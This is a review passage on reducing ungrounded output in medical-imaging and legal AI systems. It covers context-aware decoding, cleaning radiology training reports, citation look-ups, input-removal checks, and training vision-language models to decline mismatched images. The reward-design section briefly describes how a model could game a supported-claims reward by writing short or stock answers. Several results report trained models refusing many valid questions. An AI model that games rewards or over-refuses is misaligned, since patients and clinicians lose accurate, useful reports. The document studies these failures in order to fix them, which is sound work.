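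*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) documents this problem on questions that a model already answers correctly. One question was who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and the passage supplied with it named Michael Gambon. With ordinary decoding, the model answered correctly with or without the passage. Context-aware decoding changed the answer to Richard Harris, the actor who had died.

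The proposed solution chooses between the run with the input and the run without it at each step. If the two nearly agree and the run without the input is confident, the method keeps that run's choice. Otherwise, it uses the run with the input if that run is confident, and amplification if not. This preserved answers that were already right, kept most of the benefit of helpful passages, and rarely required amplification.

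This safeguard suits general knowledge better than reports on cases. A model may have correctly learned an actor's name in training, but it can't have learned the condition of a new patient's spine. If it is confident of "L4-L5" with or without the scan, the safeguard keeps the answer it gives without the scan, even though a model that doesn't use the image would show the same confidence.

Both methods need the model's probabilities for each token, which the commercial models in Tao and Agrawal's study didn't provide. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) develops the approach further, but a hospital or law firm that uses a closed model may be unable to apply it.

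### Cleaning the training reports

To stop models from inventing comparisons with earlier scans, *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* tested two ways of removing such comparisons from the training reports. In one, GPT-3 rewrote the reports without them, and in the other, a smaller model identified the words to delete. Retraining a report generator on the cleaned data raised its average BERTScore by 2.57 points, to 23.5 out of 100.

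That gain doesn't show how many false comparisons disappeared, and BERTScore is a poor measure of clinical accuracy. *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* later gave a more informative result by counting the references directly, and found that they fell by 99.8%.

Deleting whole sentences that refer to earlier exams can also remove findings that belong in the report. For example, the invented sentence "The left effusion has grown since March" contains a comparison the model can't make, but also a finding it should report. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* uses GPT-4 to rewrite such sentences so that they describe only the current scan. The example would become "There is a left effusion."

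Cleaning the data stops one kind of unsupported statement, but it doesn't make a model better at reading the scan. It also removes comparisons with an earlier scan when one does exist, and the comparison may be what the doctor most wants to know. The problem can also return at a later stage. CheXTR's language model receives a list of findings from a single visit but still writes that some of them have changed, because it learned from ordinary reports.

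Further training on a small set of reports can introduce new errors. Palau and colleagues tuned a smaller version of MedGemma on spine scans from about 170 patients. Training on labels giving the findings at each disc improved its scores, but training on report text made its performance worse, and it began to mention vertebral levels that don't exist and never appeared in the training data, such as L6–L7. The model had apparently learned the format of a disc level without learning which levels a spine has, much as DeepSeek-V3 gave wrong birthdays in the right format.

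### Looking up citations

The simplest check for legal texts is to look up each citation in a database. Hicks describes a free tool from the Free Law Project that does this for one citation at a time, and a version for software developers that checks a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. AI assistants can also connect to the database and search for real cases while they write.

A look-up shows only whether a case exists. Hicks recommends catching misused or outdated cases with a careful read and a citator, a service that tracks whether later courts have overturned a decision.

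Hicks gives no figures for how many false citations the tool catches or how often it fails to find a real one. A trial should also look at what happens after a citation is flagged. If the lawyer deletes the citation but keeps the sentence, the brief still makes a claim without support. If an AI assistant replaces it with the nearest real case, a simple search no longer reveals the error, and finding it takes an hour of reading.

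### Comparing answers with and without the input

Software can also run the removal test during use, looking for answers that don't change when the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues suggest combining this check with rephrased questions and altered images. They report that in a companion study of models that read heart images, a system with such checks kept its diagnostic accuracy and did not describe missing images, although its component models did.

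For a single patient, however, an unchanged answer may mean very little. Suppose a model reads 100 patients' wrist X-rays perfectly, and 90 of them show no fracture. Without an image, it always answers "no fracture". Its answers with and without the image match for 90 patients, even though it used every scan. A model that ignored the scans would give matching answers for all 100, so the difference between the two models appears only over many patients. A warning on every unchanged answer would flag 90 of the first model's correct reports.

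Comparing probabilities can help, because a scan may raise the model's confidence in "no fracture" from 90% to 99% without changing the words. It doesn't fully solve the problem, and *Mirage Probes* treats its comparison of answers as only a proxy for whether a model relied on the image. That study trained classifiers on models' internal states to predict the comparison's result. When *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* tested this approach as a filter, 13.1% of questions with a blank or wrong image still got an unsupported answer. A model trained to decline such questions reduced the rate to 6.4% and also answered more questions about valid images correctly (50.6%, compared with 39.4%).

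### Rewarding supported claims and training models to decline

Developers could instead build the check into training by rewarding claims that the case record supports. But if the reward is the share of claims that are supported, training will favor short, safe reports, just as factual precision does.

A reward can encourage coverage by adding one point for each supported claim and deducting nine for each unsupported one, as in Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule for a 90% confidence threshold. But if 95% of patients have no fracture, a model that writes "no fracture" for everyone still averages half a point per patient. To reward grounding, the scoring rule would have to give less credit for claims that the model would have made without the scan.

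*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* tried a related objective that rewards a model when the right image raises the probability of the right answer more than wrong images do. Used alone, this objective barely changed the rate of unsupported answers. It compares images with each other, so it doesn't teach the model what to write when it has no usable image. The model may still have learned to use real images better, but this rate doesn't measure that.

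The method that worked added examples of a situation missing from the training data, in which the image does not fit the question. Each training question appeared with its own image, a blank one, a wrong image from the same field and an unrelated one. The correct response to the last three was to decline to answer. An earlier training stage taught the component that connects the image encoder to the language model to match questions with the right images.

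The rate of unsupported answers fell in all 15 training runs, which covered ten models. The rates ranged from 45.0% to 88.2% before training and from 2.9% to 18.1% afterward. The table gives the averages over four runs for one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Image the model received | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Unsupported answers | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Unrelated | Unsupported answers | 23.7% | 3.5% |
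| Wrong, same field | Unsupported answers | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right | Failures to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Wrong images from the same field are still the hardest case. They are also the most likely mistake in a hospital, where one patient's chest X-ray can end up in another patient's file. The AI judge used for these figures tended to mark too many answers as unsupported, so the true rates are probably lower.

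Qwen failed to answer between 3.5% and 25.0% of questions with the right image, depending on the run. In one run of another model, InternVL3-8B, unsupported answers fell to 2.9%, but the model failed to answer 44.3% of valid questions, and its accuracy dropped from 52.9% to 35.9%.

Simpler methods left a similar or larger share of valid questions unanswered than training did. On a development set, telling Qwen to abstain when the image didn't support the question cut its unsupported answers from 44.7% to 7.0%, but left 38.0% of valid questions unanswered. Asking it to judge the image first cut unsupported answers to 0.8%, but left 71.4% of valid questions unanswered. A separate program that blocked mismatched images did about as well as training, with 6.0% unsupported answers and 25.8% of valid questions left unanswered, compared with 6.0% and 29.2% for training. Training led to correct answers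 on more of the valid questions (45.4%, compared with 38.4% for the program), though the original model had answered 55.2% correctly.

The training had to include the wrong images. Further training on valid images alone raised the rate of unsupported answers to 96.4%, and adding questions that the text made unanswerable still left it at 77.3%. Learning to decline questions in general evidently doesn't teach a model to check the image it is given.

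This trial tests input dependence more directly than most, but only for the image as a whole. A model could learn to reject another patient's scan and still write a stock sentence about the correct patient's scan. On HallusionBench, an external test of whether models answer from the image or from expectation, the trained model scored 56.7% and the original 56.2%, a difference within sampling error.
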